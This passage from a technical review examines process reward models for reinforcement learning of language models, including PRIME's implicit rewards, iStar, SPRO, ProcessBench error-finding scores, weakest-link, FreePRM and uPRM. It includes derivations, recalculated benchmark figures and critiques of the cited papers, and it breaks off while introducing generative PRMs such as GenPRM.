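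1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems.
2. The outcome verifier scores the answers. In mathematics a right final answer scores 1 and anything else 0. In programming the score is the share of test cases that the code passes.
3. A filter drops problems that are too easy or too hard, meaning those with an average score above 0.8 or below 0.2. A mathematics problem stays in if one, two or three of its four answers are right.
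4. The PRM and the reference model process each remaining answer. The log-ratio of their probabilities for a token, multiplied by $\beta = 0.05$, is that token's reward.
5. The PRM takes a training step on the same answers, using the cross-entropy loss and the verifier's scores.
6. The algorithm combines the token rewards and the verifier's scores into an advantage for every token.
7. The policy takes a training step with these advantages.

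The filter discards little training signal, since four equal scores would produce no outcome advantage anyway, and it gives the PRM a mix of right and wrong answers to learn from. The PRM computes the token rewards in step 4, before its own update in step 5. When the team recomputed these rewards after the update, the PRM became more accurate on the sampled answers, but the policy's training reward stayed about the same.

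For the policy's own step, PRIME uses the clipped objective from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability that the policy now gives token $t$, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the answer. Training maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right).$$

The objective stops growing once $\rho_t$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$ if the advantage $A_t$ is positive, or falls below $1-\epsilon$ if it is negative. This limits how far one batch of answers can move the policy. PRIME adds no penalty for moving away from the reference model.

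### The advantages for one group of answers

Let $r^i_s$ be the implicit reward for token $s$ of answer $i$, which has $T_i$ tokens, and let $r_o$ be the verifier's score. With $K$ answers to the problem, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$A^i_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T_i} \gamma^{\,s-t}\left(r^i_s - b_i\right) + r_o(y^i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j).$$

The last two terms compare the answer's score with the average score of the other answers. This leave-one-out baseline gives the underlying algorithm its name, RLOO. Unlike GRPO, RLOO does not divide by the standard deviation, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out. The sum applies the same idea to the token rewards, with $b_i$ as the average token reward in the other answers. Cui's printed formula uses the other answers' whole-answer rewards instead of $b_i$, but a per-token average is the natural reading because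 the paper's text describes an average and its GRPO version divides each answer's reward by its length.

The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The paper doesn't list its value among the main settings, but it was probably 1 (no discounting) throughout, because a later comparison of variants uses $\gamma = 1$ and treats one variant as identical to an earlier PRIME run.

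The shopper's problem again shows what the formula does, with three right answers and the wrong one that adds 12 and 30 to get 32. Each step counts as one token here to keep the sums short. The rewards are invented and assume a PRM that works well, giving +0.02 to every step of the right answers and its largest penalty to step 3 of the wrong one. For the wrong answer, the outcome part is $0 - 1 = -1$, and $b$ is 0.02.

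| Step of the wrong answer | Implicit reward | Reward minus $b$ | Sum from this step on | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 4 × 3 = 12 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.48 | −1.48 |
| 2. 6 × 5 = 30 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.46 | −1.46 |
| 3. 12 + 30 = 32 | −0.30 | −0.32 | −0.44 | −1.44 |
| 4. 50 − 32 = 18 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.12 | −1.12 |

The two correct multiplications get slightly more blame than the faulty addition, even though the PRM identified the error. Each step's advantage includes all later rewards, so the penalty at step 3 also counts against steps 1 and 2. Only step 4 gets noticeably less blame. The three right answers offset part of this. Their first steps have advantages of about +0.49 each, which together cancel the −1.48 on the wrong answer's first step, so a first step that all four answers share gets roughly no net push, as with outcome rewards alone.

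### Why the step credit mostly cancels

The example reflects a general property, which Cui's paper does not derive but which follows from a standard identity in reinforcement learning. Leave $b$ aside for now and set $\gamma = 1$. As before, $q_{t-1}$ is the sum of the rewards before token $t$. The rewards from token $t$ onward then add up to

$$\sum_{s=t}^{T} r_s = r(y) - q_{t-1},$$

where $r(y)$ is the implicit reward for the whole answer. The training update multiplies this by the gradient of the token's log-probability. Since $q_{t-1}$ depends only on text that is already fixed when the policy chooses token $t$, its average contribution is

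$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi}\left[q_{t-1} \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right] = q_{t-1} \nabla \sum_{y_t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = q_{t-1} \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The term $q_{t-1}$ is therefore a baseline. On average, the update is the same as if every token in the answer had received the reward $r_o(y) + r(y)$, the verifier's score plus a learned score for the whole answer. How the PRM divides $r(y)$ among the steps doesn't affect the average update.

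The argument holds only if the PRM has not yet trained on the answers it scores. PRIME meets this condition by default, because step 4 comes before step 5. The prompt filter and PPO's clipping make the cancellation approximate. The division among steps still affects noise, because each update uses only a few answers. A baseline that predicts the rest of the return makes the estimate more precise, so good step scores could speed up learning without changing its average direction. With a discount below 1, the cancellation would fail, and a token's credit would depend more on the rewards near it.

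Cui and colleagues come close to this analysis in an appendix, where they describe PRIME as potential-based reward shaping. In this method, a designer assigns a number, the potential, to every state and adds the change in potential to each action's reward. The additions can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. They take $q_t$ as the potential and conclude that PRIME also leaves the best policy unchanged. But in a task that ends, this is guaranteed only if every ending has the same potential, so that the additions sum to the same total whatever the policy does. In PRIME, they sum to the learned score $r(y)$, which differs from answer to answer. The best policy stays the same only if no wrong answer outscores the right ones by more than the verifier's reward can offset.

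### A side effect on length

That argument leaves out the baseline $b$ because $b$ does not cancel. PRIME subtracts it from every remaining token's reward, which changes the advantage of token $t$ by $-(T - t + 1)\,b$. This change depends on the answer's final length $T$, which token $t$ can influence. On average, each extra token therefore adds $-b$ to the answer's reward. The update favours longer answers if the average token reward is negative and shorter ones if it is positive.

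Early in training, the average is probably negative. Rafailov and colleagues showed that log-ratio rewards cannot average above zero on the reference model's own samples, and this holds approximately while the policy is still close to the reference model. The effect could also be large. Suppose half the answers to a problem are right and the PRM scores them a full point above the wrong ones. At $\beta = 0.05$, right answers then score about 0.03 and wrong ones about −0.97, for an average of about −0.47. An answer twice the usual length would gain about 0.47 over an equally correct answer of the usual length, nearly half the verifier's reward for a right answer. The gap between right and wrong answers may be much smaller in real runs, and the average could become positive once the policy writes mostly answers that the PRM scores highly.

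The same point undermines Cui and colleagues' argument that subtracting the other answers' rewards removes the constant that cross-entropy training leaves in the implicit reward. This constant depends only on the problem, but with a per-token baseline, the subtraction removes it only if the answers are equally long.

Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, also object to PRIME's baseline, arguing that it biases the advantages by pooling token rewards from all positions into one group. Their method, SPRO, uses a separate baseline for each token position.

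### How much PRIME adds to outcome rewards

Cui and colleagues compared PRIME with RLOO using outcome rewards alone, on five mathematics and two programming benchmarks. The fine-tuned model averaged 28.8% before reinforcement learning. After 240 steps, they report averages of 36.9% for outcome rewards alone and 41.0% for PRIME. On those figures, outcome rewards alone produced about two thirds of PRIME's gain.

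The table reports an average of 36.9% for the outcome-reward run, but the run's seven scores average 38.1%. The other averages in the table match their rows to within 0.2 points. If the individual scores are right, PRIME's lead is 2.9 points instead of 4.1, and outcome rewards alone account for about three quarters of the gain. PRIME scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on AIME.

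PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps. The paper's headline improvement of 15.1 points is relative to the model before reinforcement learning, so it includes the gain that outcome rewards alone would have produced. PRIME also reached the outcome-reward run's training reward in 40% as many steps, which the paper reports as a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Neither of these two comparisons measures accuracy on new problems.

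The benchmark averages are also noisy. PRIME averaged 36.8% at step 80, 36.5% at step 160 and 41.0% at step 240, so comparing methods at a single step can mislead. AIME has only 30 problems, and solving one more raises the seven-benchmark average by about half a point. The team reduced this noise on two benchmarks by sampling 16 answers to each problem. At step 240, PRIME scored 17.3% on AIME, compared with 15.4% for outcome rewards alone, and 49.2% compared with 43.8% on AMC, another American competition. Training with outcome rewards alone achieved 85% of PRIME's gain on AIME and 81% on AMC.

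PRIME also improved three other algorithms. REINFORCE has no baseline for the outcome reward, and the full version of PPO learns one with a separate value model. The table shows the averages across seven benchmarks at step 240, with the first entry recalculated from the individual scores.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward alone | With PRIME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 38.1 (printed as 36.9) | 41.0 | 2.9 |
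| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 | 3.6 |
| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 | 1.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 | 1.7 |

The paper doesn't report variation across repeated runs, but four gains in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. The choice of algorithm matters about as much as the PRM does, since RLOO on outcome rewards alone slightly beats both REINFORCE and GRPO with PRIME. In larger experiments, Cui and colleagues report that RLOO with PRIME still beat RLOO alone, by 3.7% in an 800-step run and about 4.4% in a run with 16 answers per problem.

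The gains in other experiments are harder to attribute to process rewards. Base models trained with PRIME, without fine-tuning first, overtook Qwen's instruction-tuned models within 32 steps at 7 billion parameters and 16 steps at 32 billion, but the plots for these runs have no outcome-reward curve for comparison. Progress levelled off after about 50 steps, possibly because the answers had become less diverse. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already wrote long solutions, 330 steps of PRIME raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 48.9% to 52.0%. PRIME matched the training accuracy of DeepScaleR, an existing recipe for the same model, in a third of the steps that DeepScaleR's first stage took. However, the team had to estimate DeepScaleR's curve from a published figure, and the completed first stage scored higher on AIME, by 33.9% to 32.1%.

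### What produces the gain

If the step credit mostly cancels, the learned score for the whole answer should account for much of PRIME's gain. One of Cui's experiments allows a partial check, although the team designed it to answer another question, whether an implicit PRM works better as a value model or as a source of rewards. The three relevant versions, with their seven-benchmark averages, are:

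- $A_t = r_o(y)$, which is plain REINFORCE: 36.0%.
- $A_t = r_o(y) - q_{t-1}$, with the PRM as a value model: 36.6%.
- $A_t = r_o(y) + r(y) - q_{t-1}$, with the PRM as a source of rewards: 37.8%.

The last two differ by exactly $r(y)$. Adding the prefix baseline brought 0.6 points, and adding the whole-answer score brought another 1.2. Cui and colleagues conclude that PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. A narrower explanation, that a second, learned outcome score helps, fits the results equally well. The differences are small enough to be partly noise, and the comparison lacks the most useful control, a run in which every token gets $r_o(y) + r(y)$ with no step scores. If that run matched PRIME, the step scores would be unnecessary.

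A learned score can help even when the verifier already identifies the right answers, because the verifier gives every wrong answer to a mathematics problem the same zero. The PRM has also learned from other problems, so it can penalise a wrong answer less if its text resembles successful solutions, and it can rank right answers in the same way. This makes the reward more detailed but less reliable. The larger total reward probably helps little by itself, because the policy's AdamW optimiser largely compensates for the overall size of the gradients.

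PRM size made little difference to accuracy. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, PRMs with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to averages of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. PRIME was also about as accurate as VinePPO, which uses Monte Carlo completions to estimate the chance of success at intermediate points. After 96 steps with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, PRIME reached 18.8% on MATH problems and VinePPO reached 18.4%, but PRIME took far less time.

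### Step rewards for agents

Step-level credit should matter more for agents, which act over many turns before they succeed or fail. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the implicit PRM to agents and called the method iStar. Each step is one turn, made up of the agent's reasoning and its action. The researchers train the PRM with DPO, a preference loss, on pairs of better and worse episodes, and use the latest snapshot of the policy as its reference model instead of a frozen starting model. The new loss and reference model are both small changes from PRIME, and results stayed about the same when Cui and colleagues tried each one on mathematics.

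The larger change is in the advantage. Each action $a_t$ gets

$$A(a_t) = A^E + \alpha\, \frac{r(a_t) - \text{mean}}{\text{std}},$$

where $A^E$ is the usual advantage for the whole episode, $\alpha$ is a weight, and the mean and standard deviation cover all step rewards in the group. The formula does not add up later rewards. An action's step term depends on its own reward, so the credit does not cancel as it does in PRIME.

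A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what the step term does instead. If $\pi_\phi$ is the PRM and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the current policy, the average update from the step reward, before normalisation and clipping, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\, \nabla \log \pi(a)\right] = -\beta\, \nabla\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\phi) \quad \text{at } \pi = \pi_{\text{old}}.$$

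iStar trains its PRM with DPO, a method designed to train policies, so the PRM is in effect a second policy trained on comparisons between episodes. The update moves the first policy towards the PRM's choice of action at each turn. This helps if the PRM has learned which individual actions matter, which is uncertain given the weak identification that Gao and colleagues describe.

Liu and colleagues tested iStar on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The policies were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The table gives average success rates over three runs. The GiGPO method compares actions taken from identical states.

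| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| RLOO, outcome reward alone | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not tested |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

iStar beats outcome rewards by 9.1 points on WebShop and 5.4 on VisualSokoban. Outcome rewards alone still deliver 86% and 93% of the improvement over the untrained agent. The lead over GiGPO on WebShop is within the variation between runs. All these scores are also somewhat optimistic, because the team took each method's best validation result.

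Ablations suggest that credit for individual actions contributed to iStar's gains. In this comparison, plain RLOO succeeded on 76.6% of WebShop tasks and full iStar on 89.1%. Success was 81.3% when the team added the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages, and 82.0% when it scored tokens instead of turns. On VisualSokoban, the game's own step rewards raised success only from 85.9% to 87.5%, compared with 93.0% for iStar. The gaps on WebShop are larger than the usual variation between runs, but the evidence is weak because each version was run only once.

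In the third test, SOTOPIA, agents pursue private goals in conversation, and GPT-4o rates their success from 0 to 10. The paper claims improvements of up to 14% when the agent talks to a copy of itself and 48% when it talks to GPT-4o. The scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16, gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%.

### Rewards from the policy itself

PRIME and iStar both train a second model alongside the policy. *rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also alternates between updating the policy and a PRM, but it learns the PRM by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from examples of good behaviour. SPRO, the method with the position-by-position baseline, uses the policy itself as the PRM instead of training a second model. A token's reward is therefore $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training.

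Wu and colleagues justify this with Rafailov's result that any language model is the optimal soft Q function for some reward, though that reward may have nothing to do with whether answers are right. SPRO sums the log-ratios from the start of the answer to the current token, then subtracts the average of this sum over all answers in the group that reach that position, including the answer itself. The difference is the process advantage, which SPRO adds to the GRPO advantage. If only one answer reaches a position, its process advantage there is zero, so an answer gets no bonus for being the longest.

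The cancellation argument applies here as well, with a surprising result. The sum over earlier tokens depends only on the prefix and drops out on average, which leaves the current token's own log-ratio. Its average update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right] = \beta\, \nabla\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

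with the KL divergence taken over the next token. Many training algorithms penalise this divergence, but SPRO's process term increases it. On average the term pushes the policy further in whatever direction it has already moved from the reference model, whether or not that direction was good. (The paper does not make this calculation, and dividing each answer's contribution by its length, as SPRO does, makes the cancellation inexact.) Such a push could speed up learning while the outcome reward keeps the overall direction right, but it adds no new information about which steps are correct.

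SPRO's reported results are nevertheless good. After 432 training steps, the average score on the seven benchmarks Cui and colleagues used rose from 27.6% to 32.3% with GRPO, 33.4% with PRIME and 36.6% with SPRO. PRIME's lead over outcome rewards was only 1.1 points in this reproduction by Wu and colleagues. They also report that SPRO's answers were nearly a third shorter than GRPO's.

Their ablation shows how unstable a reward from the policy itself can be. With the policy's log-ratio as the token reward and PRIME's way of grouping rewards, accuracy fell from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160. Cumulative sums delayed the collapse, but accuracy still fell from 38.4% at step 400 to 11.1% at step 412. Only the full method, with comparisons at matching positions, remained stable, reaching 39.9% at step 596.

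## Do implicit rewards find the step that went wrong?

PRIME's accuracy gains do not show whether its PRM gives low rewards to wrong steps. ProcessBench tests this directly by checking whether a PRM can find the first wrong step in a solution. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists ProcessBench scores for many PRMs, including both versions of EurusPRM, an implicit PRM from Cui and colleagues. The table shows averages over the benchmark's four problem sets.

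| PRM | Type | First errors found (%) | Correct solutions passed (%) | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | implicit | 32 | 31 | 31.2 |
| EurusPRM, stage 2 | implicit | 34 | 29 | 31.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | classifier, Monte Carlo labels | 20 | 79 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Math-Shepherd data | classifier, Monte Carlo labels | 19 | 95 | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B on PRM800K | classifier, human labels | 42 | 90 | 56.5 |
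| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | classifier, step labels filtered by a language model judge | 63 | 89 | 73.5 |

The implicit PRMs have almost the same F1 as the Math-Shepherd classifiers, but they catch more of the errors and wrongly flag more correct solutions, about seven out of ten. An ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, scores 32.6 with only a prompt asking it to look for mistakes.

Implicit PRMs look much better at choosing among whole solutions, but the test behind this result hardly separates good verifiers from bad ones. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares ten PRMs at picking the best of eight solutions from a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Averaged over three benchmarks, two implicit PRMs scored 60.1% and 60.0%, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 60.6%. All ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, though a perfect selector would have reached 69.1%.

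In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test by training an implicit PRM and a Math-Shepherd classifier from the same base model on the same solutions. Each was then used to choose among solutions to 500 MATH problems from three models of different strengths. The implicit PRM picked a correct solution 49.6% of the time, slightly below majority voting at 50.2%, while the classifier did so 53.8% of the time. But the implicit PRM scored higher on ProcessBench, 32.5 to 27.8, so how well a model ranks solutions is a poor guide to how well it finds errors.

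### From a ratio to a verdict

A log-ratio reward has no obvious cutoff between good and bad steps, unlike a classifier's probability, which can be split at 0.5. A reward of zero means only that training left the step's probability unchanged. Evaluators therefore choose a threshold and report the first step whose reward falls below it, or no error if none does.

In the shopper's example, the implicit rewards at $\beta = 0.05$ were −0.10 for the faulty addition in step 3 and −0.90 for the valid subtraction in step 4. A threshold of −0.5 wrongly flags step 4, and only a threshold between −0.10 and 0 catches step 3. At $\beta = 1$, the rewards were −0.72 and −0.19, so a threshold of −0.5 correctly flags step 3. Multiplying all the rewards and the threshold by ten would not change which steps are flagged. The $\beta$ used in training matters because it changes which step has the lowest reward.

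A single threshold also has to work for every solution, but a step's reward is a sum over its tokens, so long steps can drift further from zero than short ones. Rewards are not comparable between easy and hard problems either, as the ceiling on right answers showed.

Jia and colleagues chose the threshold for their implicit PRM that gave the highest F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The PRM still scored only 36.3 on that part, where the tuning should help most, compared with 77.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A poorly chosen threshold therefore can't explain most of the gap.

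The choice of threshold may explain some of this, because the search was probably coarse. The paper reports only thresholds that are multiples of 0.1. If they apply after a sigmoid, as seems likely, a threshold of 0.5 flags every step with a negative reward, while 0.4 flags only those with a reward below −0.41. The best threshold for the shopper's problem at $\beta = 0.05$ lies between the two. The results fit this explanation. At 0.5, the implicit PRM built on a Qwen model passed 30% of correct solutions and found 36% of first errors, while at 0.4, one built on a smaller Llama model passed 65% but found only 21%.

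Small errors also add up over a solution. If a PRM wrongly flags 14% of valid steps, and its errors are independent, it passes a correct eight-step solution only 30% of the time. Noisy step rewards could therefore produce EurusPRM's low score on correct solutions even if most of its step judgements were right.

### Why the scores miss the error

Classifier PRMs can score poorly too. Two rows of Zhao's table use the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as a classifier, and its F1 is 28.9 with Monte Carlo labels and 56.5 with human labels. The solutions also differ, but the labels are the most likely reason for the gap. Monte Carlo labels and implicit rewards both come from final answers and estimate the chance of success, while ProcessBench tests whether a model can tell if a step is valid. Much of the gap between 31 and 73.5 probably comes from whether the training signal estimates success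 or judges validity.

Another problem with implicit PRMs, identified by Gao, Chen and colleagues, is that outcome labels only weakly determine the scores of prefixes. An early experiment by Jia and colleagues shows how severe this problem can be. They trained a classifier to give an error probability for every prefix of a solution, took the highest of these as the prediction for the whole solution, and compared it with the outcome label. The last prefix is the whole solution, so the model could fit the labels by judging that prefix alone, even though taking the highest probability seems sensible when any error makes a solution wrong. On 1,024 wrong solutions, the model's average error probability stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped. Its F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench rose at first and then collapsed. Although this model was a classifier, an implicit PRM can also fit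 the outcome labels while assigning the error to the wrong step.

Another possible cause is the dependence on surface wording that Razin and colleagues found in log-ratio models. Jia and colleagues cite this finding as a weakness of implicit PRMs but do not test it on steps. A direct test would reword the valid steps of a solution without changing the mathematics and count how often the PRM's judgments change. Without such a test, this explanation is plausible but has only indirect support.

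### The weakest link

Jia and colleagues' explanation is that an implicit PRM's reward is a sum over steps, so the cross-entropy loss spreads its gradient evenly across the steps, as shown earlier. They argue that a PRM trained this way cannot tell a wrong step from the valid ones before it.

An implicit PRM can still learn to assign credit statistically, from many solutions, so "cannot" is too strong. The argument works better as a claim about efficiency, because a model that assigns blame to specific steps should need fewer examples to learn where errors are.

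Their alternative directs the blame with a weighted average. A classifier gives each prefix $t$ a probability $p_t$ that it contains an error, and the prediction for the whole solution is

$$\hat{p} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\, p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{T} e^{p_j/\alpha}}.$$

Training uses cross-entropy to compare $\hat{p}$ with the outcome label. The prefixes with the highest error probabilities get the largest weights, so training affects them most. The average approaches the maximum as $\alpha$ shrinks and the plain mean as $\alpha$ grows. Suppose the four prefixes of the shopper's solution have error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The plain mean is 0.48 and the maximum is 0.9. With $\alpha = 0.2$, $\hat{p}$ is 0.85 and the last two prefixes have 98% of the weight. With $\alpha = 1$, $\hat{p}$ is 0.61 and they have 68%.

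The researchers prove that for a small enough $\alpha$ and unlimited data, only the true step labels minimise the loss. The proof in effect assumes that every valid prefix has at least some fixed chance of leading to a right answer. Real training data are much less informative than unlimited data, since most long prefixes occur only once.

The weakest-link model, trained on outcome labels for Math-Shepherd's solutions, scored 40.2 on ProcessBench with the Qwen base model and 37.6 with the Llama one. The implicit PRMs scored 32.5 and 30.9. With the Qwen base, the weakest-link model scored higher because it passed 88% of correct solutions, while the implicit PRM passed 30%. It found fewer of the first errors than the implicit PRM did (28% compared with 36%).

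These results also give only limited support to the weakest-link idea, because the main experiments use $\alpha = 1$, the value that scored best on the MATH part of ProcessBench. At that setting, the most suspicious prefix can have at most $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the least suspicious one, which is closer to a plain mean than to a maximum. The guarantee for small $\alpha$ doesn't apply either. For a ten-step solution whose only error is in the last step, a perfect verifier would give the first nine prefixes a probability of 0 and the last a probability of 1. Then $\hat{p}$ would be only 0.23, so the loss would penalise the verifier's correct output. Larger values of $\alpha$, which weight the prefixes more evenly, lowered F1 on grade-school problems but raised it on the two olympiad-level sets. The improvement over implicit PRMs may owe as much to replacing the log-ratio with a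 classifier as to giving suspicious prefixes more weight. Training a classifier with a plain sum of step scores would help to separate the two effects.

A second experiment had more encouraging results. The researchers took 30,000 human-annotated solutions from PRM800K and kept only one label for each, marking whether the solution contained any error. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a newer 4-billion-parameter base model, the weakest-link model scored 64.3, close to the same model trained on all the step labels. On a dataset covering 14 subjects, including law and physics, it scored 46.0 at finding the first error, compared with 49.5 with full step labels. A model can therefore learn to locate errors from a single label per solution, at least when the label reflects whether the reasoning is sound.

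A final answer is a less reliable label because flawed reasoning can end in a right answer. To measure the effect, Jia and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct solutions with flawed ones labelled correct, and the score fell only from 64.3 to 62.0. Such mislabelling is therefore unlikely to explain why training on Math-Shepherd's outcomes gave 40.2. The different solutions and base model probably matter more.

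### Copied labels

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder method on the same Math-Shepherd solutions and the same Qwen base model. It copies the outcome label to every step, so all steps of a wrong solution count as wrong. With ordinary cross-entropy, the best prediction for a prefix would then be the share of solutions with that prefix that reach a right answer, which is again a chance of success.

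FreePRM gives the classifier a way to avoid committing itself to doubtful labels. For each step it outputs three probabilities that sum to 1: right ($p^r$), wrong ($p^w$) and a buffer ($p^b$) for uncertain cases. The loss for a step labelled right is

$$-\log\left(p^r + c\, p^b\right),$$

and for a step labelled wrong, $p^w$ replaces $p^r$. The factor $c$ is a coin toss that gives 1 with probability $p^b$ and 0 otherwise. When $c = 1$, the buffer counts towards whichever label the step has, so a false label does less damage. The last step has no buffer and gets three times the weight, because the outcome label is most reliable there.

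The random factor is meant to stop the model from putting everything in the buffer. Sun and colleagues try to prove that it does, but they get the direction of the update backwards. They find a large negative gradient of the loss with respect to $p^b$, which would make gradient descent raise $p^b$ further. If $p^b = 1$, then $c$ is always 1 and the loss is zero for either label. The factor may still help in practice, because the model has to choose between right and wrong whenever $c = 0$.

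FreePRM's average F1 was 53.0, far above the 28.9 of the classifier trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels. It also beat the weakest-link model's 40.2, though Jia and colleagues leave it out of their comparison. It found 41% of first errors and marked 79% of correct solutions as correct.

These scores are sensitive to the setup, however. In tests with 20% of the data, F1 was 28.5 with neither the coin toss nor the extra weight on the last step, 34.3 with the coin toss alone, and 49.1 with both. Raising the last step's weight from 3 to 5 lowered F1 to 35.9. Using 40% of the data instead of 20% lowered F1 from 49.1 to 41.7, which suggests large variation between runs. The results also depend on the threshold for $p^r$. A threshold of 0.9 worked best, and F1 dropped sharply beyond that. The Math-Shepherd classifier passed 95% of correct solutions, so a stricter threshold might have raised its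 score too.

### No labels at all

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* does without outcome labels as well. The method, uPRM, relies on what a general language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, already knows about mathematics. It inserts a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, and reads off the probabilities that the model gives to these signs. For a first error at step $j$, the score is

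$$S(j) = \log p_j^- + \sum_{t<j} \log p_t^+.$$

If the supposition is that there is no error, every step gets a plus sign and the first term disappears.

uPRM scores about 13 solutions together in one long text, so that the earlier solutions and their signs serve as examples for the later ones. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a classifier, built on the same language model, to choose error positions with high joint scores. This created a loophole. A text in which every solution has the same verdict is easy to predict, so the score could be high when all solutions were marked correct or all were marked wrong at the first step. The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about three quarters of the verdicts in a batch are of these two kinds.

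The classifier trained on joint scores judges each solution separately. Its F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench average 48.4, clearly better than the 37.2 the original model averages when it judges each solution by the probabilities of the plus and minus signs. But in Zhao's table, the original 14-billion-parameter model averages 52.2 without extra training when it writes an analysis before its verdict, so it could evidently identify errors better than those probabilities indicated.

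### Does a training reward need to find the error?

A defender of implicit rewards can reply that ProcessBench tests the wrong skill. Reinforcement learning requires an estimate of the chance of success, which may hardly drop after an error that the policy usually corrects.

This reply explains missed errors better than false alarms. In a correct solution, the chance of success ends at 1, so a good estimate of it should rise overall. The estimate can dip along the way, and a threshold near zero would flag even a small dip, but dips large enough to matter should be uncommon. Since EurusPRM flags about 70% of correct solutions, either the threshold is badly placed or the step rewards are very noisy, and noise is also a problem for training.

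*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defends its own PRM in a similar way and supports the defence with reinforcement learning experiments in which a solution's reward depended largely on its lowest step score. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks over three runs.

| Policy | Outcome verifier alone | uPRM alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 |
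| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 (before reward hacking set in) |

The researchers also trained a supervised version of the PRM on the human step labels for the same solutions. It was probably better at finding errors, but the smallest policy reached only 45.8 with it as the reward, and training collapsed within 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. So a PRM that is better at locating errors isn't necessarily a better reward. But the experiment doesn't show that implicit PRMs are good rewards, because uPRM classifies validity and passes about twice as many correct solutions as EurusPRM.

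PRIME may work about as well when its rewards blame the wrong step, because the way the reward is divided among steps mostly cancels out of its average update. That tolerance isn't evidence that step-level credit helps. In iStar the credit doesn't cancel, so rewarding the wrong action pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Two experiments would settle much of this. The first would compare implicit rewards with the quantity they are supposed to estimate. For each step, it would measure the change in success rate by sampling many completions from just before and just after the step, then compare that change with the step's reward. Gao, Chen and colleagues' weak result for single tokens is discouraging, but they used only one completion per token. The second experiment would shuffle the step rewards within each solution during training, keeping their total the same. If the policy learned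 just as well from shuffled rewards, their placement would not matter, and a low ProcessBench score would be harmless. If it learned more slowly, the original rewards must contain some useful step-level credit, even if they locate errors poorly.

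## How do GenPRM and ThinkPRM judge steps by writing critiques?

Language models are often better at finding errors when they write an analysis before giving a verdict, as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was on ProcessBench. Generative PRMs build on this by training a model to write a critique of each step. Two appeared in April 2025. GenPRM, by Zhao and colleagues, can also run code to check a step. ThinkPRM, from *Process Reward Models That Think* by Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, learned from only 1,000 critiques.

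### From a flawed step to a score

One of Zhao's examples shows the whole procedure. The problem is to simplify cos 54° cos 4° − cos 36° cos 86°. The solution's first step uses a correct identity, cos(90° − x) = sin x, but replaces cos 86° with sin 2° instead of sin 4°. GenPRM evaluates the step in four stages.

1. It writes an analysis. Here the analysis is wrong, because it repeats that 86° is 90° − 2° and accepts the substitution.
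2. It writes a short Python program to compare cos 86° with sin 2°.
3. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the text. The two values are not equal.
4. GenPRM continues writing from there. After a second comparison and several false starts, it works out that 90° − 86° is 4°, and gives the verdict "No".

A verdict is a word, but ranking and training need a number. GenPRM's score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes" at the point where the verdict is due:

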